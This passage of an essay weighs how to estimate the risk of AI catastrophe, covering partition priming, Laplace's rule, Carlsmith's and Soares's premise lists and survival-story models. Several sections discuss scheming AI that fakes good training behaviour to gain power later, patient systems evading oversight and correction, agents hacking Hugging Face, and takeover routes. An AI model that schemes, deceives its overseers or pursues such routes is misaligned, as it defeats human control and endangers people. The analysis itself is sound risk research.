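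People's estimates depend on such divisions. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that estimates lean towards giving each case an equal probability, and that the wording of a question affects how many cases people have in mind. When asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two cases, and their answers lean towards one half. When asked the equivalent question of how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven cases, and their answers lean towards one seventh.

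In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the research with 603 Americans online and judged the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the original study's entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Partition priming also affects people who give a range instead of a single number, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

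Something similar happens when people judge how likely one thing is, assuming that another is true. Fox and Levav, in *Partition-Edit-Count*, found that people tend to list the possible events, cross out the ones that the assumption excludes, and count what remains. Someone whose list is "AI catastrophe, AI utopia, nothing much changes" would cross out the last item if told that transformative AI arrives, and put the probability of catastrophe at one half. Someone with the same knowledge of AI whose list also includes slow improvement under human control would put it at one third.

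Giving every possibility an equal probability is still sensible in some cases. If a ring is in one of ten identical boxes and we have no clue which, each box should get a probability of one tenth, because no other way of dividing the possibilities is as natural. But the future of AI can be divided in many natural ways. Catastrophe looks unlikely if we count many safe outcomes and only one catastrophic outcome, and nearly certain if we do the reverse, so the method cannot justify falling back on a very high or very low probability of catastrophe.

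### Laplace's rule

Past cases might provide a less arbitrary fallback. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for predicting an event from a record of similar trials. It begins by treating every possible long-run frequency, from never to always, as equally likely. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The classic use is the sunrise problem, in which someone who knows no astronomy has seen the sun rise on each of n days. The chance that it will not rise tomorrow is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as the days pass but never reaches zero.

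With AI, the result depends on what we count as a trial. If only superhuman machines count, there have been no trials, because nobody has built one yet, and the rule gives 1/2 for catastrophe and 1/2 for safety. If each major invention since the beginning of agriculture is a trial, and there have been about a hundred, the risk is 1/102, or about 1 percent. If 10,000 smaller technologies also count, the risk is about 0.01 percent.

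Alexander uses the figure of a hundred inventions to show how easy it is to get the opposite answer. He suggests that a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor always wiped out its predecessor. With 12 catastrophes in 12 trials, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 13/14, or about 93 percent.

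The successor species are a poor set of trials. Researchers often don't know why an early human species disappeared, some species lived side by side for a very long time, and a population that slowly evolves into another has not been wiped out by it. The inventions are poor trials too, since ordinary tools don't make plans. Counting farm tools as a thousand separate inventions would lower the estimated risk without adding evidence about AI.

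Even the answer for no trials depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. The usual extension of the rule to k outcomes replaces the 2 in the formula with k. If the outcomes are extinction, disempowerment and safety, each starts with a probability of one third, so catastrophe starts at two thirds rather than one half. Laplace's rule therefore has the same problem as equal shares until there are enough relevant trials to outweigh the starting assumption.

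### Persistence of the status quo

Another natural fallback is to expect things to continue as they are. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of someone who claims that college will be obsolete in ten years. College has been far from obsolete for hundreds of years, so that person has to explain what will be different about the next ten.

Modern humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule would put the risk of extinction in the next century at about 0.03 percent. But none of those centuries contained transformative AI. Once we assume that it arrives, we are predicting what happens after a large change in the conditions under which humanity survived, much like predicting whether a college will stay open after losing all its students.

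The status quo still deserves some weight, since even large changes leave many things unchanged. Electrification transformed factories but did not abolish families, states or property. People will also try hard to stay alive whatever else changes. This counts more against extinction than against disempowerment, because conquered peoples have often survived without keeping their independence. Someone who expects the status quo to persist could therefore reasonably give extinction a much lower fallback probability than lasting loss of control.

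The argument for any particular fallback could also be mistaken, so the formula applies to it too. Suppose a person is 80 percent confident that past inventions are the right comparison, which gives a fallback of 1 percent, and would otherwise choose 50 percent. Their fallback should be 10.8 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that inventions are the wrong comparison. If they also give the argument for catastrophe a 30 percent chance of being sound, their overall risk is about 35 percent. A fallback near zero requires more confidence in a particular set of precedents than the precedents for superhuman AI justify.

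### Counting possible minds

Some arguments for catastrophe apply the principle of indifference to the goals an AI system might have. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines such an argument about "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. To scheme, a system must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and expect that scoring well now will bring it or other AI systems more power.

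The strict version of the argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly every such goal gives it a reason to score well for now. A system that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy version. He argues that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training would avoid them. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". His estimate, which he says comes from his gut, is about a 25 percent chance of scheming, assuming that the system pursues goals, that developers train it roughly as they trained systems in 2023, and that they cannot read its thoughts well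 enough to catch it.

#### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which counting predicts that neural networks will overfit, meaning that they will give the right answers to their training examples but fail on new ones. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so a function that fits all the examples can give any answer to the other 99,999,008 pairs, and almost all such functions are useless at addition. If counting were a good guide, the network should have been useless too, but it learned to add pairs it had never seen.

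Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. Such networks were easy to find and often closely resembled the ones that ordinary training produces, yet ordinary training avoided them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw from all the networks that fit the data, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

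In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others defended a corrected way of counting, which counts the settings of a network's internal connections that produce each behaviour. Simple behaviours have more such settings than complicated ones, so this method favours a network that has learned addition over one that has memorised 992 answers. The corrected count avoids the parody's conclusion, but its result depends on which behaviours are simple. One critic in the same discussion asked what counting still added if simplicity determined how much weight each behaviour received.

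Another reply, which seems stronger, is that the success of ordinary training is good evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. We know that a network has learned addition because it passes tests on new problems. A capable schemer would also pass tests, because passing them is part of its plan.

Belrose and Pope can answer that systems usually learn something close to what their developers intended, and that small corrections help when they don't. In an experiment mentioned in the same discussion, a program was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to look for it. This is encouraging, although the program was far too simple to pretend to have the goal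 its developers intended.

#### What is the right thing to count?

Counting possible goals raises the same difficulty as counting possible futures. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds this difficulty in a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues showed that most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open. A system has only one option left after shutdown, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

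Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same mathematics implies that most systems would go there. Either they would, and developers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible system would treat Dreamland as another way of being shut down. In the second case, the number of states is little guide to what the system will do.

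He adds the everyday example of a man who could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values the man puts on these four outcomes would make him a criminal, but his decency isn't luck, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The answers differ because "at random" has no single meaning until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

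A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author answered with an analogy from biology. Of all possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce legs, yet many intelligent animals have legs because evolution selected for them. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should count for less the further it is from how developers train AI.

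The number of possible goals is a reason not to assume that good goals will appear by themselves. Developers don't assume this, which is why they train their systems so heavily. But a count of possible goals can't support a 90 percent risk of catastrophe without evidence about what the training does.

Belrose and Pope cannot get their 0.1 percent chance of spontaneous scheming just by rejecting the counting argument either. They also offer positive reasons, for example that training favours behaviour that changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must suddenly behave differently when it notices a chance to escape. But these reasons could be wrong too. Someone who is 90 percent confident in them, and would otherwise accept Carlsmith's 25 percent, should put the chance of scheming at about 2.6 percent, which is about 26 times Belrose and Pope's estimate.

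### Who bears the burden of proof?

People often presume that nothing terrible will happen unless someone proves otherwise, much as a court presumes a defendant innocent. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. They had assumed that it couldn't and mistook this assumption for a finding, but nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence either way.

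Karnofsky suggests that the burden is better understood as the amount of evidence needed to move from a starting probability to the claim. When people find a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely, and this gives the starting probability. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain how her company differs from the many start-ups that did not become Google.

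Karnofsky applies this to the arrival of transformative AI, not to what follows. He gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that ours is the most important century in history. If humanity has had somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries, and has as many ahead of it, an average century has between one chance in 1,000 and one in 100,000 of being the most important. He argues that ours is unusual for several reasons, including that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, so the lower end of that range is too low. But even if he starts from one in 1,000, to reach 15 percent he needs evidence that is about 176 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

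He also considers a report that estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive from little more than how long people had been trying to build it. The report's best guess, as of 2021, was an 8 percent chance by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. These starting probabilities are much higher, so the burden of proof is much smaller. More generally, he objects that some rules of suspicion would lead everyone who ever lived in an important century to conclude that they did not.

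Once we assume that transformative AI has arrived, that part of the burden no longer applies. The rest depends on the fallback. To move from a fallback of 20 percent to a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, we would need evidence 36 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. From 50 percent we would need evidence 9 times more likely, and from 1 percent, 891 times. An optimist who wants to move from 50 percent down to 2 percent also needs strong evidence, 49 times more likely if catastrophe isn't coming than if it is. That is more than the pessimist needs to get from 50 percent to 90.

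#### The case for a special burden on extinction

We still have good reasons to ask more of someone who predicts extinction. Thorstad observes that it is not enough to show that power would be useful to an AI system. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Many people want some power, few would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. So anyone who predicts that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity is predicting behaviour that is very rare among the intelligent agents we know. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs an equally strong argument.

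This is a real regularity, so it is a better reason for doubt than strangeness alone. But the agents are nearly all humans, who evolved to live together and are seldom powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Thorstad also reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused for the right moral reasons. That encouraging answer shows an understanding of morality, but it doesn't show that the understanding would govern what a system does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so even though they could probably have explained why hacking is wrong.

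Another reason is that a claim should be testable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that two prominent advocates of the case for extinction offer no theory that data could refute. An argument with this flaw deserves less trust, because its supporters could not have discovered that they were wrong. The same objection applies to confidence that people will keep control of superhuman machines forever, because no amount of success with weaker machines could fully test that belief.

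A third reason is that people could lose medicines and wealth that AI would have brought if governments stopped its development because of a mistaken argument. Thorstad says that the unusual level of political concern about existential risk from AI should rest on an equally strong argument.

When people decide what to do about a risk, high stakes can lower the burden of proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues. They could not prove that the shuttle would explode, but a modest chance was enough to justify a delay.

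An obvious objection is that anyone could then stop any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the problem arises only when the claimed probabilities are tiny, and that the probabilities for AI are not. That reply works for someone with a fallback probability of 20 percent, who would need a strong argument for safety before treating the danger as negligible. It works less well for someone who has good grounds for a fallback probability of one in a million and also finds every argument for catastrophe worthless.

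## Does the safe future or the catastrophic one need more things to go right?

A familiar outcome can be unlikely if it needs many things to happen together. Say an outdoor wedding needs a dry afternoon, a band that turns up, a caterer who delivers, trains that run and a healthy bride. If each has a 90 percent chance and none affects the others, the chance of getting all five is about 59 percent, although nothing in the plan is strange. A strange outcome can also be likely if it can come about in many ways. For example, something that almost nobody predicted will probably happen in world politics next year, because so many different events would count.

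Someone who doesn't count strangeness as evidence against either future may still think one is less likely because it needs more conditions. Sceptics say that many things must go wrong for an AI catastrophe to happen, while pessimists say that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known list of premises for catastrophe comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

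| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
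| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Little of his original optimism came from doubt that such systems would be possible by 2070. If we assume they will be, we can drop the first premise, and the other five multiply to about 8 percent. He mostly doubted the third and fifth premises. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing power.

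Carlsmith warns that a long list of premises can mislead in several ways. People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite every incentive to prevent it, that would be evidence that we might also fail to stop them from doing worse. Someone who forgets this will give the fifth premise too low a probability. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability.

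The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, even for this one type of catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two. But he warns against using very few premises, because it can be hard to see how many conditions a short argument needs.

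The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Carlsmith got about 1 percent when he used the lowest probabilities he found reasonable for every premise, and about 40 percent when he used the highest.

### Soares's many routes to ruin

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argued that most possible outcomes are disastrous and only a narrow range is safe. He was replying to people who had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to follow a narrow path to disaster. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent.

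His rough list of what has to go right includes the following:

- Some way of using AI to prevent a disaster has to exist, and a leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have time to carry it out. This probably requires either that one organisation is years ahead or that all the leading ones are cautious.
- Governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an artificial general intelligence to study.
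- The organisation that builds the system has to tell real solutions from fake ones, under great pressure of time, and listen to employees who notice danger.
- Its staff must not leak the technology or leave to found a careless rival.

Soares acknowledges that this list can mislead in the same way as a list of premises for catastrophe. Some items can make up for others, since a very good technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. The items are also correlated, because they all depend on how competent people are.

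A common cause can make it much more likely that everything goes right than multiplying the separate chances would imply. Suppose ten things have to go right, and there is a 20 percent chance that people are competent. If they are competent, each thing goes right 95 percent of the time, and otherwise each goes right half the time. Each thing then has a 59 percent chance on average, and multiplying ten of these gives a 0.5 percent chance of success. But the correct figure is about 12 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that people are competent.

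Soares accepts that humanity's chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about its competence. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the American government's mistakes early in the COVID pandemic. The example is fair, but governments and companies also helped develop effective vaccines within a year, so the pandemic is mixed evidence.

A reader of the essay objected that Soares's argument also depends on a premise he left out, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defends something close to this premise. It argues that AI could quickly outperform people at science and engineering because it has many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. Engineers can also design AI for such work and improve software by adding computing power, which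 they cannot do with a brain.

This is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people at science and engineering. But there can be many routes to that step and still only a few to catastrophe. An AI system that surpassed every engineer would still need a reason to harm people and a way to do it that nobody stopped.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives his own probabilities for a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument.

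| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |
| The last two, assuming the first | 7% | 90% |

The last row, calculated from their figures, shows that they disagree almost entirely about what happens after such systems become possible. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85 percent for the first premise, his total would rise only to about 6 percent. But Soares's 90 percent applies to systems that arrive by 2070, and he told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if they arrived later.

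### How the choice of steps changes the answer

If catastrophe requires six premises to be true, the failure of any one of them prevents it, at least by that route. In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrites his argument as a case that we will be fine. In the shorter version, he gives a 35 percent chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If somebody can, he gives a 65 percent chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If they are, he gives an 80 percent chance that the dangerous ones don't disempower humanity. Together these give about a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

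The two versions are logically equivalent, but people may not give consistent answers to them. Suppose someone knows little about AI and gives every step in any argument a 75 percent chance. If she breaks catastrophe into five steps, she will give it a 24 percent chance and safety a 76 percent chance. If she breaks safety into five steps instead, the figures are reversed, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

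Yudkowsky calls the first of these mistakes the multiple stage fallacy. A simple check is to break down both outcomes and add their probabilities. In this example each outcome gets 24 percent, so the total is 48 percent when it should be 100. The check shows that something is wrong, but not which figure is further from the truth.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suspects that Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is too low because he asks what it would take to avoid a catastrophe, rather than what it would take to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The second question makes it easier to see everything that people would still have to achieve.

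Both sides seem partly right about what each outcome requires. To be safe, humanity has to avoid every route to catastrophe, as Soares says. But one working safeguard can be enough to block a route, so catastrophe requires several failures on the same route, as Carlsmith's premises suggest.

The answer then depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, with three independent safeguards on each. If each safeguard fails 20 percent of the time, each route is open 0.8 percent of the time, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all five is about 96 percent. If each safeguard fails 60 percent of the time, each route is open about 22 percent of the time, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 30 percent. So we can't tell which future is more likely just by counting the conditions for each.

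Reducing one risk of catastrophe can also increase another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most capable models to governments and other trusted parties. This could reduce some dangers but increase the danger that a few people gain too much power. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. If there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of avoiding all three is 73 percent. A measure that lowers one risk to 5 percent but raises another to 15 leaves that chance almost unchanged.

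### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues divide the ways humanity could stay safe into four stories. In two of them, AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. In the other two it does, but humanity survives. They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where humanity is destroyed only if a danger gets through the holes in every slice.

In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. One argument for this story is that intelligence is made up of many abilities, so "more intelligent than humans" may not have a clear meaning. Another is that language models could run out of human writing to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems may learn to improve one another. They add that a disaster may not require superintelligence, because millions of systems about as capable as people could pose a threat if they ran much of the economy and many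 weapons. They also think a shortage of data is more likely to delay progress for decades than for thousands of years, the period they consider.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI more powerful. People could choose this after a long public debate, somewhat as they abolished slavery, or AI systems could persuade them. An accident could also shock them into it, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the age of the passenger airship. But people don't agree that AI is dangerous enough to ban, developers could make a great deal of money from it, and a country that stopped would still face the risks its rivals create. Accidents and other harms don't always lead to bans either. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and cars kill more than a million. Some disasters have held back a technology, but none has yet done so for a thousand years.

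The alignment story requires only that powerful AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity. They could be indifferent to us, and might care only about obscure mathematics or leave for outer space. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifference would last. Almost any goal requires energy and materials that people also want, and even an indifferent system might resist human attempts to control it. Companies also want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so a laboratory whose system left Earth would presumably keep trying until it built one that stayed and worked.

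In the oversight story, some systems do want to destroy humanity, but people detect them and turn them off. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a switch. People might use AI to improve the safeguards, but a new capability could still outpace them for a while. Success could also tempt developers to accept slightly less control in return for much more power.

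Each survival story has its own conditions. People would have to agree on a ban, for example, then enforce it and maintain it for thousands of years. This supports Cappelen and colleagues' claim that survival stories can be as speculative as stories of destruction. But several of their challenges to survival stories are speculative too. Nobody knows whether an AI system that wanted to study mathematics would fight people for electricity or buy it.

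Their definition of survival is also broad. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of any meaningful choice as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone. If AI systems governed the world but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, they would say humanity had survived. Anyone who regards a permanent loss of political influence as catastrophic should therefore expect a higher risk than their method gives.

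### The same figures once powerful AI arrives

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate their method with several imaginary people, who give each story a chance of success if the earlier ones fail. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives the probability that humanity is destroyed. If extremely powerful AI arrives, both plateaus have failed, and only alignment and oversight can still protect us. The last column below is calculated from their figures and does not appear in their paper.

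| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction if extremely powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | about 48% | 72% |
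| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 66% | 81% |

The arrival of extremely powerful AI raises the optimists' risk estimates most in relative terms. The strong optimist's estimate becomes a hundred times higher, because most of the original optimism was confidence that such AI would never exist. The pessimist's estimate rises only from 66 to 81 percent, because the pessimist never expected the plateaus to help much. The ratio between the pessimist's estimate and the strong optimist's also shrinks, from 6,561 overall to 81 once extremely powerful AI arrives.

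This calculation reuses the original figures for alignment and oversight, because they already assumed that both plateaus had failed. However, "extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival. AI could transform the economy without being that powerful, so the last column may overstate the risk from transformative AI in general.

The people in the table are hypothetical, and their figures don't come from a survey. The moderate optimist's 50 percent for every story is less neutral than it looks, because the resulting risk depends on the number of stories. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance of success would cut the risk after arrival from 25 to 12.5 percent, and splitting oversight into two safeguards could do the same.

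The table is more useful for working out what a given level of confidence requires. To keep the risk below 5 percent after extremely powerful AI arrives, someone who thinks alignment and oversight are equally reliable must give each at least a 78 percent chance of success. For oversight, that is the chance of success after alignment has failed and people face systems that would like to escape their control.

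### Safety has to last

Extinction needs to happen only once, whereas safety has to continue. If the risk of catastrophe is r each year, the chance of surviving t years is:

(1 − r)^t

With a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving for a century, 37 percent for 1,000 years and 5 percent for 3,000 years. This is why Cappelen and colleagues think oversight would have to be almost perfect.

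One reply is that the risk will not stay constant, because people will improve their safeguards and could use AI to do so. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century. The chance of surviving for 1,000 years is then about 82 percent, and it hardly falls after that.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that progress in safety would be uneven. Each new capability could create a dangerous period before people learned to manage it. If 99 years in every century were safe but the remaining year carried a 5 percent risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 60 percent. This answer assumes dangerous new capabilities keep appearing for a very long time. They might stop appearing if people, or AI systems acting for them, became able to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous system. Soares thinks survival depends on roughly this kind of action.

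Uncertainty about the risk also makes long survival more likely than the simple formula implies. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 57 percent instead of 37 percent, because the risk has a 50 percent chance of being zero.

Catastrophes other than extinction also have to last. People could recover from a collapse, and AI systems that had disempowered humanity would have to keep their power for the loss to be permanent. If they lost it to other AI systems, though, humans might still not regain it. The fact that safety has to last is therefore a stronger reason to doubt it when the alternative is extinction than when it is disempowerment. It is also a much weaker reason over the next century than over the next 3,000 years.

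### Developers choose what to build

Developers test an AI system, change what they dislike and discard versions that disobey, so even a system that starts with dangerous goals may end up with safe ones. The counting arguments for catastrophe rest on the false assumption that developers pick a system's goals at random.

Grace gives an economic reason to expect less dangerous systems. She imagines a range of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a better one might also control the windows. The most determined machine would upgrade the house, fund research, influence the culture and build a mining empire, but nobody would want to buy such a machine. If very determined machines cause trouble for their owners, buyers will prefer ones that pursue their goals less relentlessly. Grace notes that employers also often prefer people who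 predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

She admits that the market would probably still produce machines more determined than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than their owners. A company that can gain a lot from a ruthless system might also accept some risk to itself.

Grace also doubts that a small error in a system's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so an AI system given all of them except our dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that people make this kind of mistake when they write down values from memory. A program that has learned faces from a great many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

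This is a good reply to the worry that AI will misunderstand us. It is less helpful against the worry that a system will understand our values and only pretend to share them. Grace accepts that such a system could have almost any values. Carlsmith regards such pretence as a fairly specific behaviour and expects people to be looking out for it.

The method optimists most often cite is training on human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers adjust it towards the highly rated ones. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* discusses one optimist's estimate of about a 70 percent chance that such training will keep the large majority of AI systems from threatening our existence, if they become able to seize power. The optimist allows that these systems might still do as much harm as a human criminal, or destabilise the economy. Cappelen and colleagues are less confident,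 because good ratings today do not show that a system's goals will stay the same in very different circumstances. If we accept the 70 percent and assume oversight has a 50 percent chance of working when alignment fails, the risk after extremely powerful AI arrives is 15 percent.

### People can correct failures

Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before AI does damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. Companies would lose money, governments would pass laws, and researchers would learn how their methods fail. Rivalry between AI systems could also produce warnings, because a system that wants to take over may attack before it is ready if it expects a stronger rival with different goals to appear soon. If the attack fails, people will watch the next system more closely.

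A patient system would not give such a warning. Carlsmith notes that it might behave well for a long time after its release, until it judged that seeking power was worth the risk. The safeguards that worked on weaker systems would then have to work on the first try against a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

How worrying this is depends on how different the stronger system is. Drugs that are safe in mice are often, but not always, safe in people, and researchers can reduce the danger by learning why the exceptions occur. But testing becomes much less informative if the system is trying to pass.

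Even an effective safeguard can have a bad side effect. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity. This suggests that people should treat a narrow escape as seriously as an accident, though it doesn't justify letting accidents happen.

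### Killing everyone is hard

To cause extinction, an AI system must be both hostile and able to kill everyone. Most intelligent beings lack that ability. None of the eight billion people alive could conquer the world alone. People also live on every continent, can survive without computers, and would take drastic measures against a serious threat, so a system that failed in its first attempt might not get another.

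To seize power, an AI system would need to be good at many things, including strategy, hacking, engineering and persuasion. Running a large company requires many of the same skills. No person comes close to being the best at all of them, but AI abilities have tended to improve together. GPT-4, for example, was better than its predecessor at almost everything. A sceptic who expects AI systems to specialise as people do may therefore be wrong.

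Soares thinks destroying the world is easier than protecting it, because a system that doesn't care about people can use many crude methods, while protecting the world requires a more delicate plan. His main example is tiny machines that spread through everyone's blood and then kill them all at once. Carlsmith replied that if you rule out such machines, engineered diseases and almost unlimited hacking, it becomes harder to describe how a single system would take over. He conceded that methods nobody has thought of may be the largest danger.

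This difficulty is a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt disempowerment. AI systems that already ran companies, armies and government offices could leave people powerless without killing them. The systems would still need to overcome resistance, but people who relied on them for food and electricity might find it hard to resist.

The difficulty of conquering humanity also protects people most from the earliest systems, because if a system is too weak to do it, developers will probably build a stronger one. Someone who finds conquest implausible should therefore lower their estimate of the risk in the first years after transformative AI arrives more than their estimate of the risk over several centuries, unless they expect our defences to improve at least as quickly as the systems that threaten us.

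## Does writing both futures out in full change how plausible they seem?

People who discuss AI usually write out the steps to a future only when it is catastrophic. They describe how an AI system deceives its developers, copies itself onto other computers and designs a virus. They summarize the alternative as things turning out fine, so nobody can count the steps it would take.

"Things turn out fine" sounds ordinary because it summarizes every safe future without describing any of the events in them, and "things go badly" would sound just as ordinary. A full account of a future in which humans stay in control would have to explain who gives orders to machines more capable than any person, why the machines obey, what happens when the people giving the orders die or lose an election, and what stops everyone else from building a machine that disobeys.

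Detail can make an outcome seem more or less likely. A reader may find a detailed story stranger than a summary and believe it less. But in many experiments, mostly about familiar matters such as illness, elections and sport, people thought an outcome more likely after reading or imagining it in detail. So telling only the catastrophe in full could make people too worried about AI or not worried enough.

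### The conjunction fallacy

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman called breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

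They found the same mistake in predictions. In April 1982 they asked 245 students in British Columbia about events that might happen the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together.

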